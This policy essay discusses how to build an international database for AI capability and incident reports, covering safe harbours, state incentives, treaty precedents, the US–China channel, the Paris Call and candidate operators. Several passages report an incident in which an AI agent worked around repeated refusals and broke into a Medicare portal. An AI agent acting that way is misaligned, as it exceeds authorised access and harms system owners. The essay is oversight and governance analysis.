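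The FAA has a separate programme for companies, which is closer to what the database needs. An airline that discloses its own violation can receive a letter of correction instead of a fine. To qualify, it must tell the FAA promptly after finding the problem and normally before the agency learns of it, stop the violation at once, and submit a plan to prevent another one. The FAA knows which airline is reporting, so the programme relies on milder treatment, not anonymity, to encourage reports.

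### Whether safe harbours excuse negligence

One objection to GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbours for AI developers is that a company has less reason to be careful if it can avoid punishment for carelessness by filing a report.

A safe harbour can lower costs for a company that would have reported anyway, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the chance of discovery is 30%. Without a safe harbour, silence has an expected cost of 12 and reporting costs 8, so the company reports. A safe harbour cuts the cost of reporting to 2, but the public learns nothing new. If the chance of discovery is 10%, silence has an expected cost of 4 and reporting without a safe harbour still costs 8, so the company stays silent. Here a safe harbour leads the company to report, because reporting now costs only 2. In both cases, the incident costs the company less than it would without a safe harbour,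 which weakens its incentive to prevent the next one.

Punishing concealment more heavily avoids this. If D rises from 40 to 160 and the chance of discovery is 10%, silence has an expected cost of 16, so the company reports at the full cost of 8. It also has more reason than before to prevent incidents. But very heavy penalties for hiding known incidents can also discourage a company from looking for them. By Lehane's account, OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because it went back through 50 petabytes of data, and a good rule should not deter that kind of search. Combining milder treatment for prompt reports with stiffer penalties for concealment looks better than either alone, and a duty to keep and review logs would make ignorance a less attractive defence.

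Safe harbours usually have limits that deal with the worst cases. Protection normally depends on reporting promptly, before the authorities find out, and on fixing the problem. It does not cover crimes or repeated violations. It can prevent a regulator from imposing a fine but still let victims sue for their losses. It can also cover only the report itself, so investigators can still use other evidence, such as server logs or witnesses.

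OpenAI would not have qualified for protection under aviation's ten-day rule. Its security team had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August, so the deadline would have been 22 August at the latest, almost three weeks before the email. A similar rule would have given the company a strong reason to write sooner, and would not have protected it after the delay that annoyed the Australians.

The requirement that a violation be inadvertent is harder to apply. OpenAI did not intend its agent to break into anything, but the agent worked around repeated refusals to get the data. If only the company's intentions counted, almost every unauthorised action by an agent would qualify for protection. A better test would be whether the company took reasonable precautions, including whether it had a good reason to let a model with reduced safeguards reach the live internet. A company that ignored an obvious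 danger would then lose its protection, however quickly it reported.

An international database would expose developers to regulators in several jurisdictions, a complication that American aviation doesn't have. If Australia promised not to fine a developer for what it reported, a regulator in California or Brussels could still read the entry and open a case. Participating governments would have to agree not to use an entry against the company that filed it, or at least to honour one another's safe harbours. Otherwise a company's lawyers would judge the risk of reporting by the strictest regulator with access to the entry.

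## Why a government would report or stay silent

A government could give the shared database information from developers in its country, and it could also report on AI that its own ministries, armed forces and intelligence services build or use. The developers' information would mostly contain other people's secrets, but reports on the government's own AI would involve its own secrets, which no regulator can make it disclose.

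### Passing on a company's report

Suppose an American company tells the US government that its new model can break into well-protected software. If the government forwards the report to the database, hospitals in Canada and Japan can prepare. In return, the government could expect similar warnings about models built in China or France. And if one of the company's agents later broke into a foreign system, the government would find it easier to convince the victim that the break-in was an accident.

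But forwarding the report exposes the company to foreign regulators and shows rival countries how far American developers have got. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he did not want to merge American AI programmes with China's and wanted to keep the technological advantage, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*.

Forwarding reports could also lead companies to report less. Much of what the US government learns about unreleased models comes from companies that have no clear legal duty to share it. A company that expects its report to reach the EU or the Chinese government will probably include less in it.

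A government might also want to withhold a report so that it can use the capability itself. If an intelligence service learns that a model can find unknown flaws in software, it may prefer to try the model on foreign targets before anyone fixes the flaws. Developers should therefore be able to file reports directly with the database, with a copy to their government.

### Reporting its own systems

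The easiest uses of AI for a government to report are its own civilian ones that are not very secret, such as a tax office's use of a model to pick out suspicious returns. The tax office risks embarrassment if the model flags the wrong people, but a foreign enemy would gain little from knowing about the system.

A government has reasons both to report and to hide its military and intelligence uses of AI. It sometimes gains by revealing a weapon, because a weapon nobody knows about can't deter anyone. It may also want to prevent a misunderstanding. For example, if a navy announces a trial of unmanned boats, a neighbour is less likely to treat a stray one as an attack. But many capabilities work only while they are secret. A method of getting into foreign networks, for instance, loses its value once the targets know about it.

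Reporting such a use can also amount to a confession. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, Trump told reporters after visiting Beijing in May 2026 that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, and that Xi had talked about American ones. Each government evidently believes the other carries out cyberattacks, and neither is likely to report its next operation to the database.

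### What states have reported before

States have accepted reporting duties about other dangerous subjects, with mixed results.

| | International Health Regulations | Biological weapons returns | UN Register of Conventional Arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Legally binding notice to the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing a potential international emergency | A yearly return, which states have promised to file but which no treaty text requires | A voluntary yearly report on exports and imports of major weapons |
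| Participation | 196 states are bound, and notices depend on events | Fewer than half the parties for most of its history, and only recently more than 100 of nearly 190 | More than 100 states a year in the early 2000s, roughly 40 to 70 in most years since the mid-2010s |
| Quality | Depends on each country's laboratories and candour | Uneven, with many "nothing to declare" forms | Useful on numbers of weapons, but the two sides of a sale often disagree |
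| Consequence of silence | No penalty, but the WHO can demand an explanation | None | None, though a trading partner may report the sale |

The health regulations are the closest model for what the database would need, because they require governments to report suspected events. A government must notify the WHO if it judges that an event meets at least two of four criteria: its health impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Governments must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza.

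Reporting can do a country serious economic harm. A 1994 outbreak of plague in Surat cost India more than $1 billion in lost trade and tourism, by some estimates. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken before the announcement. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at genetic sequencing.

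The regulations are meant to limit such losses. A state that significantly restricts international traffic beyond what the WHO recommends must give its reasons within 48 hours. But the WHO can't fine the state or lift the restriction, and many states ignored its advice during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Governments face no penalty for failing to notify the WHO either, but the WHO can act on news stories and other unofficial reports without waiting for a government to notify it. The government then has 24 hours to give a first reply. States added this power after the SARS epidemic. The first SARS cases appeared in southern China in November 2002, but Beijing did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked Beijing about it the next day and got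 information on 3 January, which was later than the regulations allow but far faster than in 2003.

The annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention are a weaker precedent. The convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, so in 1986 its parties agreed to exchange information every year. They expanded the reporting forms in 1991, and the forms now cover high-security laboratories, defensive research programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. A state can tick a box to declare that it has nothing new to report, and it decides whether the public may see its report. A small UN office collects and circulates the reports but has no authority to check them.

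The Soviet Union filed returns from the first year, 1987, while it was running an enormous secret biological weapons programme. Russia acknowledged the programme in its 1992 return, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Honest states can use these forms to reassure one another, but the Soviet returns gave people false reassurance.

The arms register began in 1992, after the Gulf War made governments uneasy about how Iraq had built up its forces. States report how many tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other heavy weapons they sold or bought. The exporter and importer both report each sale, so one state's report can show what the other left out.

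Politics has damaged the UN Register of Conventional Arms more than secrecy has. China stopped reporting in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed only in 2007. Several Arab states stayed away because the register leaves out nuclear weapons. Much of the later decline in reporting came from states that had no arms trade to report and stopped sending empty forms.

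Reporting a new AI capability could bring a country losses like South Africa's. If China reported that one of its models had gained a dangerous ability, the US government might take this as evidence that too many advanced chips were reaching Chinese developers, and tighten its export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese official who read that would have little reason to volunteer a capability report. Participating governments could promise not to base trade restrictions on a database entry, but experience with the health regulations suggests that some would break the promise when frightened.

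### Military systems

No state appears to have offered to report its military AI capabilities to other countries in general. Most existing arrangements exclude military AI. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 covers only non-military subjects.

Governments have come closest to offering to report new AI capabilities in a political declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of countries have endorsed. These countries promise to release appropriate information about how they carry out the declaration's principles, which include testing systems and training the people who use them. A government could fully keep this promise without revealing what any weapon can do.

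UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has studied confidence-building measures for AI since 2022. These are steps states take to make each other's behaviour easier to predict, usually without a binding treaty. Ioana Puscas, who wrote the institute's main papers on the subject, distinguishes the risks of the technology itself, such as systems that fail or that people trust too much, from its effects on international security, such as miscalculation and escalation. The measures under discussion include exchanging military doctrines and testing practices, naming officials whom other states can contact, and sharing information about incidents. These measures are much more modest than a capability report, and states could begin some of them before agreeing on what counts as military AI.

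Progress at the UN has been slow. In December 2024, the General Assembly asked states for their views on military AI, and a year later it called for informal meetings in Geneva in 2026. A separate group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 and was due to report to a review conference in 2026. None of this work requires states to report capabilities. The two leading AI powers also want different things from the UN. In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026), while Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

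The two presidents reached some understanding about military AI in Shenzhen in November, but its scope is uncertain. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In the same interview, he described an agreement that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would let a machine choose targets during an operation that a person had started. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("super intelligence") reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

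The main argument for leaving military systems out of the database is that the countries with the most advanced models would refuse to join if they had to describe their weapons, and the database would then lose their civilian reports as well. Military entries would also be the most attractive to steal, and other states couldn't check them without access that no army would grant.

Armed forces may put AI to its most dangerous uses, and a broad military exclusion from reporting is easy to abuse. If the exclusion covered every model an army had bought, a developer could avoid reporting by signing a defence contract.

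The best compromise would be to exclude the design and performance of military systems, but not the general-purpose models they are built on. A developer would still report what its model could do in tests, whoever bought it. Governments would report accidents that affected another country, which that country would often notice anyway. They could also file a short yearly statement of the broad purposes for which their forces use AI, such as logistics, surveillance or choosing targets. The arms register suggests that some states will accept this, since states report numbers of weapons to it but not how they work. But governments could leave AI out of the statement with less risk of being caught than if they hid an arms sale, because an importer knows what tanks it has bought, while a foreign state may not know that a targeting system exists.

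### The US–China channel

The United States and China have gone further than most governments towards exchanging warnings about AI, but they have published very little about how the exchange would work.

At first, only Beijing announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to them, and CSIS noted soon afterwards that Washington had issued no similar statement. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, took up the idea during trade talks in September and, according to Lianhe Zaobao, discussed a system for notifying each other of major AI incidents that reached the level of national security.

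On the night of 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November. They would also set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both plans the next day. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

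The American and Chinese accounts differed mostly in wording. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry used "artificial intelligence" and said only that it respected the American term. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry counted the September talks as the first session of the dialogue. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Safak, citing the American administration, described the November talks as the first.

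Nobody has published the criteria for using the channel, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested quite different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

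Triolo's threshold would have covered a case like the Medicare break-in in Australia, but Chan's would not. Neither would cover a model that gained a dangerous ability in a test. Bessent has mentioned a wider agenda for the talks, including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But discussing these topics would not in itself oblige a government to report on them.

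Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divided the possible incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments could plausibly warn each other about accidents and about attacks by criminals, but a government that had ordered an attack would not report it through the channel.

Each government also has to learn of an incident before it can pass on a warning. Triolo said both governments would first need domestic rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents. Washington has demanded such reports, but without clear legal authority, and China's quickest reports come from the victims of break-ins, not from AI developers. So if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company's servers, Beijing might hear from the victim within hours, while Washington might not know until the developer noticed.

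By November, the channel still seemed to be a plan. In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said that at the coming talks in Shenzhen the US and China would share testing methods and create a direct way to send alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

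Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. The reports describe the presidents talking about AI but mention no formal session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. They also don't mention a working channel.

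### What would make reporting reciprocal

Two governments that distrust each other can still exchange reports if each expects to lose more from a breakdown than it would save by hiding something. Let c be the cost of filing a sensitive report each year, b the value of the other side's report, and n the number of further years the exchange is likely to last. Let p be the chance that the other side discovers a withheld report and stops sending its own. Withholding one report saves c but risks losing b − c in every later year, so honest reporting pays if

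c < p × n × (b − c).

With invented figures of b = 10, c = 4 and n = 9, a government should report if the chance of discovery is above 4/54, or about 7%. If it loses 8 by reporting instead of 4, the chance has to be above 8/18, or 44%. If the exchange is likely to last only one more year, a government that loses 4 needs the chance to be above 67%, and one that loses 8 has no reason to report even if discovery is certain.

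This is a problem for the United States and China. The leading country has more secrets to give away and less to learn, so its c is higher and its b is lower. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States has the advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The expected length of the relationship is also short. Their tariff truce runs only to 10 January 2027, and Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

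The formula leaves out a good deal. More than one official decides what a government sends, the government can file a vague report instead of none, and an undiscovered omission may still harm it if an accident turns into a crisis as a result. But the formula is still a reason to start with information that a government loses little by sharing. Bessent's proposal to exchange testing methods fits this, because a government can explain how it tests for cyber ability without revealing how its best model scored. A government also loses fairly little by reporting an accident that hit the other country, since that country may already know about it.

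Each government could be given access only to the categories of information it contributes. A government that shared only its testing methods would see only other governments' testing methods, and would have to file its own capability reports to read theirs. This would stop a country from getting access to everything by filing one harmless report. Governments could also exchange routine reports on a fixed date, so that none would have to go first.

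Urgent warnings should be exempt from this bargaining. If the United States discovered that China had hidden a test result, it could reasonably stop sharing its own test results. It should still warn China if an escaped AI agent were attacking Chinese hospitals, because the patients have nothing to do with the dispute and the attack could spread to other countries.

### Countries without a frontier developer

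Most countries have no company that trains the most capable models, so they would have few new capabilities to report. They could still report many uses and harms, which tend to appear wherever people use the models. South Africa found Omicron because it had good laboratories and was looking for new COVID variants. A country whose hospitals, banks or schools adopt AI quickly could similarly notice a new use, or a new kind of fraud, before the developer's own government did.

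These countries could also help combine information from both sides of an incident. A developer knows what its agent was supposed to do, while the owner of the computer the agent broke into knows what it took. As with the arms register, a report from one side would make the other's silence more noticeable. Australia could have reported the Medicare portal break-in even if OpenAI had never mentioned it publicly, but only after someone had told Australia about it.

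In return for reporting, a small country's government would get warnings that it can't produce itself. It also has less to lose by reporting, because it has no major domestic AI company to protect. Its main risk is that an entry about a failure in a hospital or power company would show attackers where the country's defences are weak, so the public version of the entry should not name the hospital or company until it has fixed the problem.

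A lack of staff is probably the bigger obstacle. Few of the countries in the World Internet Conference's study had stable arrangements for reporting incidents, so many governments would probably have nobody collecting the information. The biological weapons and arms returns also suggest that officials with nothing to declare soon tire of yearly forms. For these countries, a short form due only when there is something to report, with help filling it in, would be more useful than an annual return.

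## Who would run the database and act on its reports

Someone would have to read the reports, decide which ones matter and warn the people who can act on them. No international body does this now. In November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies promised parts of such a system in a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but they did not choose anyone to run it.

### The Paris Call

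The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting on 9 November, and about 50 people joined by video. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) contains three commitments.

Under the first, governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. The Élysée, Macron's office, described it as a common repository open to the public, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

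The second commitment concerns responsibility. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They also promise to have a way to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law needs to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

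The third covers information sharing, reporting and early warning. The alerts would concern serious cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". A capability report could plausibly count as a precursor signal. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing this information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments do firmly commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers.

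The repository would resemble the public level of the shared database, and the alerts would resemble its restricted levels. Neither would have an obvious place for a test result that was too sensitive to publish but not alarming enough for an alert. The developers' promise to disclose capabilities has no deadline or named recipient, so a company could keep it by publishing a system card on release day, as the big developers usually do already. The governments don't promise to report the AI they build or use themselves.

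The official lists of signatories conflict. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil-society signatories. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI.

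The three extra countries may have signed late, since the declaration was still open to new endorsements. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan among the first endorsers. Dutch officials may instead have listed everyone who attended. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, citing the Élysée, names eight countries whose leaders joined the meeting. Those eight and France are the nine on the Dutch list, but the article names only six countries as signatories.

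The best-supported count is therefore six countries and ten companies. BetaKit and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, give the same figures. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither official list, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

The Dutch government's version of the text and the one in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits the word.

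CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he didn't object to the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the Élysée's announcement included neither a timetable nor sanctions.

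The critics are right about enforcement, but it matters more for the alerts than for the repository. Journalists and competitors could see if a company published no test results in a public repository, whereas nobody outside the company would notice if it failed to send an alert.

### From a report to a repair

Under an American design from 2024, a coordinator inside the US government would receive reports of dual-use capabilities, and working groups of government agencies would act on them. Dual-use capabilities are those that could seriously threaten public safety but may also help defenders. The design is modeled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing.

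In 2024, a presidential order required some developers to give the US government their test results. The design called for Congress to strengthen that requirement, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An international version would also lack a single government that could compel reports.

Suppose testers at a Canadian developer find that an unreleased model can take over a type of pump controller used by water companies in 30 countries.

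**Receipt.** Somebody has to read a developer's report promptly, which did not happen with OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal. A duty officer would confirm that the developer sent the report, give it an identifier and ask for missing details. In the American design, independent researchers could report too, and developers would publish rules for receiving researchers' findings.

An international operator would need staff at all hours who could work in several languages. The developer would send the Canadian government a copy at the same time.

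**Triage.** The coordinator then decides how urgent the report is. The American design recommends a common method based on one that security teams use for software flaws. The coordinator answers a few questions, and the answers lead to an action instead of a score. For the pump controller, the questions might be whether the attack works outside the laboratory, who else has a similar model, and how many people depend on the pumps. The coordinator would use the answers to decide whether to watch the problem, pass it on that week or alert someone immediately.

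Too many reports would make this much harder. If the definition of a dangerous capability is vague, companies may report everything to avoid liability for leaving something out. The American design cites the CyberTipline, a US hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material, as a service that has struggled to handle its reports.

The operator should decide which countries need to know about each report, and let each of those countries decide how urgent it is. A US coordinator could rank reports by the danger to the United States, but no single ranking works for 30 countries, because the same type of industrial controller might run most of the water supply in one and almost none in another.

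To warn water companies, the coordinator in the American design passes the report to the working group for that kind of risk, whose lead agency would know the companies or know who does. An international operator could not keep a list of every water company in the world, so each country would have to name a contact who answers at night and can reach the right people. The developer would give the exact details of the flaws directly to the controller's manufacturer, and governments would get the less detailed version that their level of access allows.

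**Response.** The manufacturer writes a patch, and the water companies install it or disconnect the controllers from the internet. The developer can postpone the model's release, or let defenders use it to look for more flaws. Cloud companies can tighten the security around the model and keep records of who uses it.

The design includes a similar cyber case, in which the government and developers use a model's new ability to protect critical infrastructure. In its other example, which is harder to address, someone improves an open-source tool for biological design, and the new version meaningfully helps people design pathogens. Nobody can recall the tool, and human bodies can't be patched like software, so governments can only follow the technology and gradually develop countermeasures.

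Foreign defenders may also lack access to the model they need. In June 2026, Trump asked Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its advanced models, according to Boursorama's *Les dirigeants du G7 s'engagent à renforcer leur coopération en matière d'IA*. The G7 countries then discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use such models to build better cyber defences. Without such a scheme, a Japanese agency might receive the warning but be unable to test the attack itself.

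The operator also could not order a water company to install a patch. In December 2025, the Future Society convened 36 experts from 12 countries, including people from the OECD, national AI institutes and frontier developers. Its summary, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, argues that early detection is valuable only if somebody can then intervene. It adds that regulators rarely have both the expertise to understand what developers tell them and the legal authority to act on it. These ideas were not a consensus, but the Medicare case supports the first one, because the warning helped only once the agency had acted on it.

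After responding to a warning, defenders tell the coordinator what they found and fixed, and the coordinator corrects the entry and notifies everyone who received the earlier version. An American agency could require other agencies to report back if Congress gave it the power. A foreign government has less reason to reply, because it might have to admit that half its pumps were still vulnerable. The database operator could ask each country only whether it had received the warning and whether it needed help, and get the number of patched controllers from the manufacturer.

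### How much warning defenders would get

A dangerous ability does not stay with one developer for long. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models match a capability about four months after it first appears. Let L be this lag, R the delay before the developer reports, and H the time the operator and governments take to pass the warning on. The warning time is

W = L − R − H.

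Four months is about 122 days. If a developer took 84 days to report, as OpenAI did when it told Australia about the Medicare break-in, and the operator forwarded the report instantly, defenders would have 38 days left. If the operator took five days to forward it, they would have 33.

The table gives the warning time for other delays, with H set to zero. The right-hand column uses a lag of seven months, the top of the UK institute's range.

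| Delay before the report | Warning time if open models follow in 4 months | Warning time if they follow in 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 122 days | 213 days |
| 29 days | 93 days | 184 days |
| 84 days | 38 days | 129 days |

These figures are only illustrative. They rest on four assumptions: the lag starts on the day the testers find the capability, an average lag applies to this capability, nobody steals the model, and defenders do nothing until the warning arrives.

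The 84-day delay is also a pessimistic estimate for reporting a capability, because it includes the weeks before OpenAI noticed the break-in, whereas testers normally know the result of their own test. A better comparison is the 29 days OpenAI then took to report the break-in, which would leave 93 days.

Reporting before release could give defenders more time. OpenAI published its suspicion about Astra 27 days before it released the model. If the four-month lag is counted from release, a warning on that day would have given defenders 149 days before similar open-weight models appeared. But Astra's customers got the model after 27 days, so defenders would have had to rely on its safeguards for the remaining four months.

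Whether 38 days is enough depends on who has to act. A cloud company can fix its own servers in days, but a water company may have to send engineers to hundreds of pumping stations, and it can't switch them all off at once. For the biological tool, even the longest time in the table would probably be too short to develop and approve a new vaccine.

### Possible operators

The **OECD** already has an incident form, a news monitor and a scheme through which companies report on their safety procedures. It took part in the Paris meeting, and its 38 members include the United States but not China. Companies evidently trust it with information that isn't very sensitive, but it publishes most of what it collects, and its AI work gives it little practice in protecting test results that a foreign intelligence service would want. It also doesn't test frontier models, so it would need outside help to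 judge a report about one.

A **UN body** could include almost every country. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* reports that the heads of the main AI laboratories addressed the Security Council in September 2026, and that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned there of unanticipated capabilities in frontier models. But addressing diplomats is a much smaller step than sending them confidential test results. China wants the UN to lead on AI, but the Trump administration does not. A UN body would also have to refuse some of its nearly 200 members access to the most sensitive entries, and each refusal would cause a political dispute.

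International organisations can move quickly after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents through the International Atomic Energy Agency. However, they already had an agency to run it. Radiation detectors in other countries had also made the accident hard to hide, whereas a new AI capability leaves no similar trace for other countries to detect.

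The **International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science** has more of the necessary technical skill. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and renamed it about a year later at a meeting in San Diego, when the UK became its coordinator. The Paris Call gives it a role in making evaluation methods and results easier to compare.

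The network's members include governments that already test frontier models, and developers already give the UK institute early access. But the members have agreed to work on the science of evaluation, not to receive urgent warnings, and their resources differ widely. The US institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). China is not a member, and would have little reason to send secrets to a network coordinated by Britain.

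In an open letter of 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists asked for an international body with a registry of serious incidents. A **new agency** like this could have secure systems, its own testers and a multinational staff that no single country controlled. It would also need a mandate to receive capability reports, because a registry of serious incidents would not cover the pump-controller report, which describes an attack that has not happened.

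A new agency would also take a long time to set up. Britain will chair the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and hopes its members will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the summit that November. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the agreement to cover quick incident reporting and independent checks on developers, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is an advantage over the Paris Call. But on Epoch AI's estimate, open-weight models could catch up with today's best closed models about eight months before the summit, and any new agency would still have to hire staff.

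**Linked national databases** could start much sooner. The Future Society recommends both national incident databases, which India has announced, and shared international repositories. Some governments are already linking the institutes that could run these databases. Britain and Canada agreed in October to share information on frontier risks and capabilities and to explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). France and Germany agreed in July that their evaluation bodies would cooperate more closely, though the announcement included no specific projects or funding, according to Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026).

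Governments might trust this arrangement most, because each would keep its own records and choose what to share. It would also suit governments that take different approaches to regulation. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, defended such differences after the Paris meeting, according to Libnanews. But the number of agreements would grow quickly as countries joined. If every country made an agreement with every other, ten countries would need 45 agreements and 30 countries would need 435. With a central operator, each country would need only one. Poorer countries would probably wait longest for an agreement.

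| Operator | Membership | Trust | Technical skill | Secrecy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 countries, without China | Fairly good among members and companies | Good at forms and data, weak at testing | Little practice with dangerous test results | Quick to start, untried at urgent warnings |
| UN body | Nearly every country | China favours it, the US government does not | It would need to hire experts | Difficult with so many members | Probably slow |
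| Institute network | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Good among companies, poor in China | Strongest, but uneven | Manageable in a small group | Quick to start |
| New agency | Unknown | It would have to earn it | Potentially strong | Potentially strong | Probably years to set up |
| Linked national databases | Any countries that agree | Good between allies | Varies by country | Each country guards its own records | Quick between close partners |

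The institute network is the best place to start for capability reports, mainly because its members could tell a serious report from a bad one. It would need a small permanent office to receive reports and pass them to national contacts. The OECD could run the public repository promised in Paris, since it already has a common form and has published company reports. This split would also keep the most sensitive information away from the organisation that publishes reports.

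The British government should not run the office alone, because it would then see other countries' secrets before they saw Britain's. Staff from several member countries could share the work. A rule could forbid governments from using reports for their own intelligence operations, but it would be hard to enforce, so the office should still avoid collecting working exploits.

The United States belongs to the network but did not sign the Paris Call. If it refused to let the office handle American reports, the office would lose its most important source. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, unlike Google and Meta, signed the Call themselves, so they could still file reports directly with the office unless the US government forbade it.

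Chinese reports would need another route. The planned US–China incident channel could carry urgent warnings between the two governments, but other countries would depend on the US to pass them on. A separate UN contact point, limited to emergencies and open to every country, would be a useful backup. Diplomats could agree on a contact point much more easily than on a full database, because members would not have to read one another's test results.

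## Checking that a report is correct

When the office receives a capability report, it can ask an outside evaluator to repeat the developer's test. This check has six steps, and the developer can obstruct any of them.

| Step | What the evaluator needs | What the developer may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the exact model | The version's identifier, and some proof that the company is serving that version | Inspection of the weights |
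| Obtain access | An account for a released model, or special permission for an unreleased one | Early access, a version without safeguards, or the model's raw reasoning |
| Reproduce the test conditions | The test, prompts, tools and computing budget | Secret test questions and in-house tools |
| Repeat the runs | Time and computing power for enough runs | Free use of the model, or more than a few days with it |
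| Compare the results | Logs of the developer's own runs | Logs that contain trade secrets |
| Publish a judgement | Freedom to publish | Permission to use confidential information |

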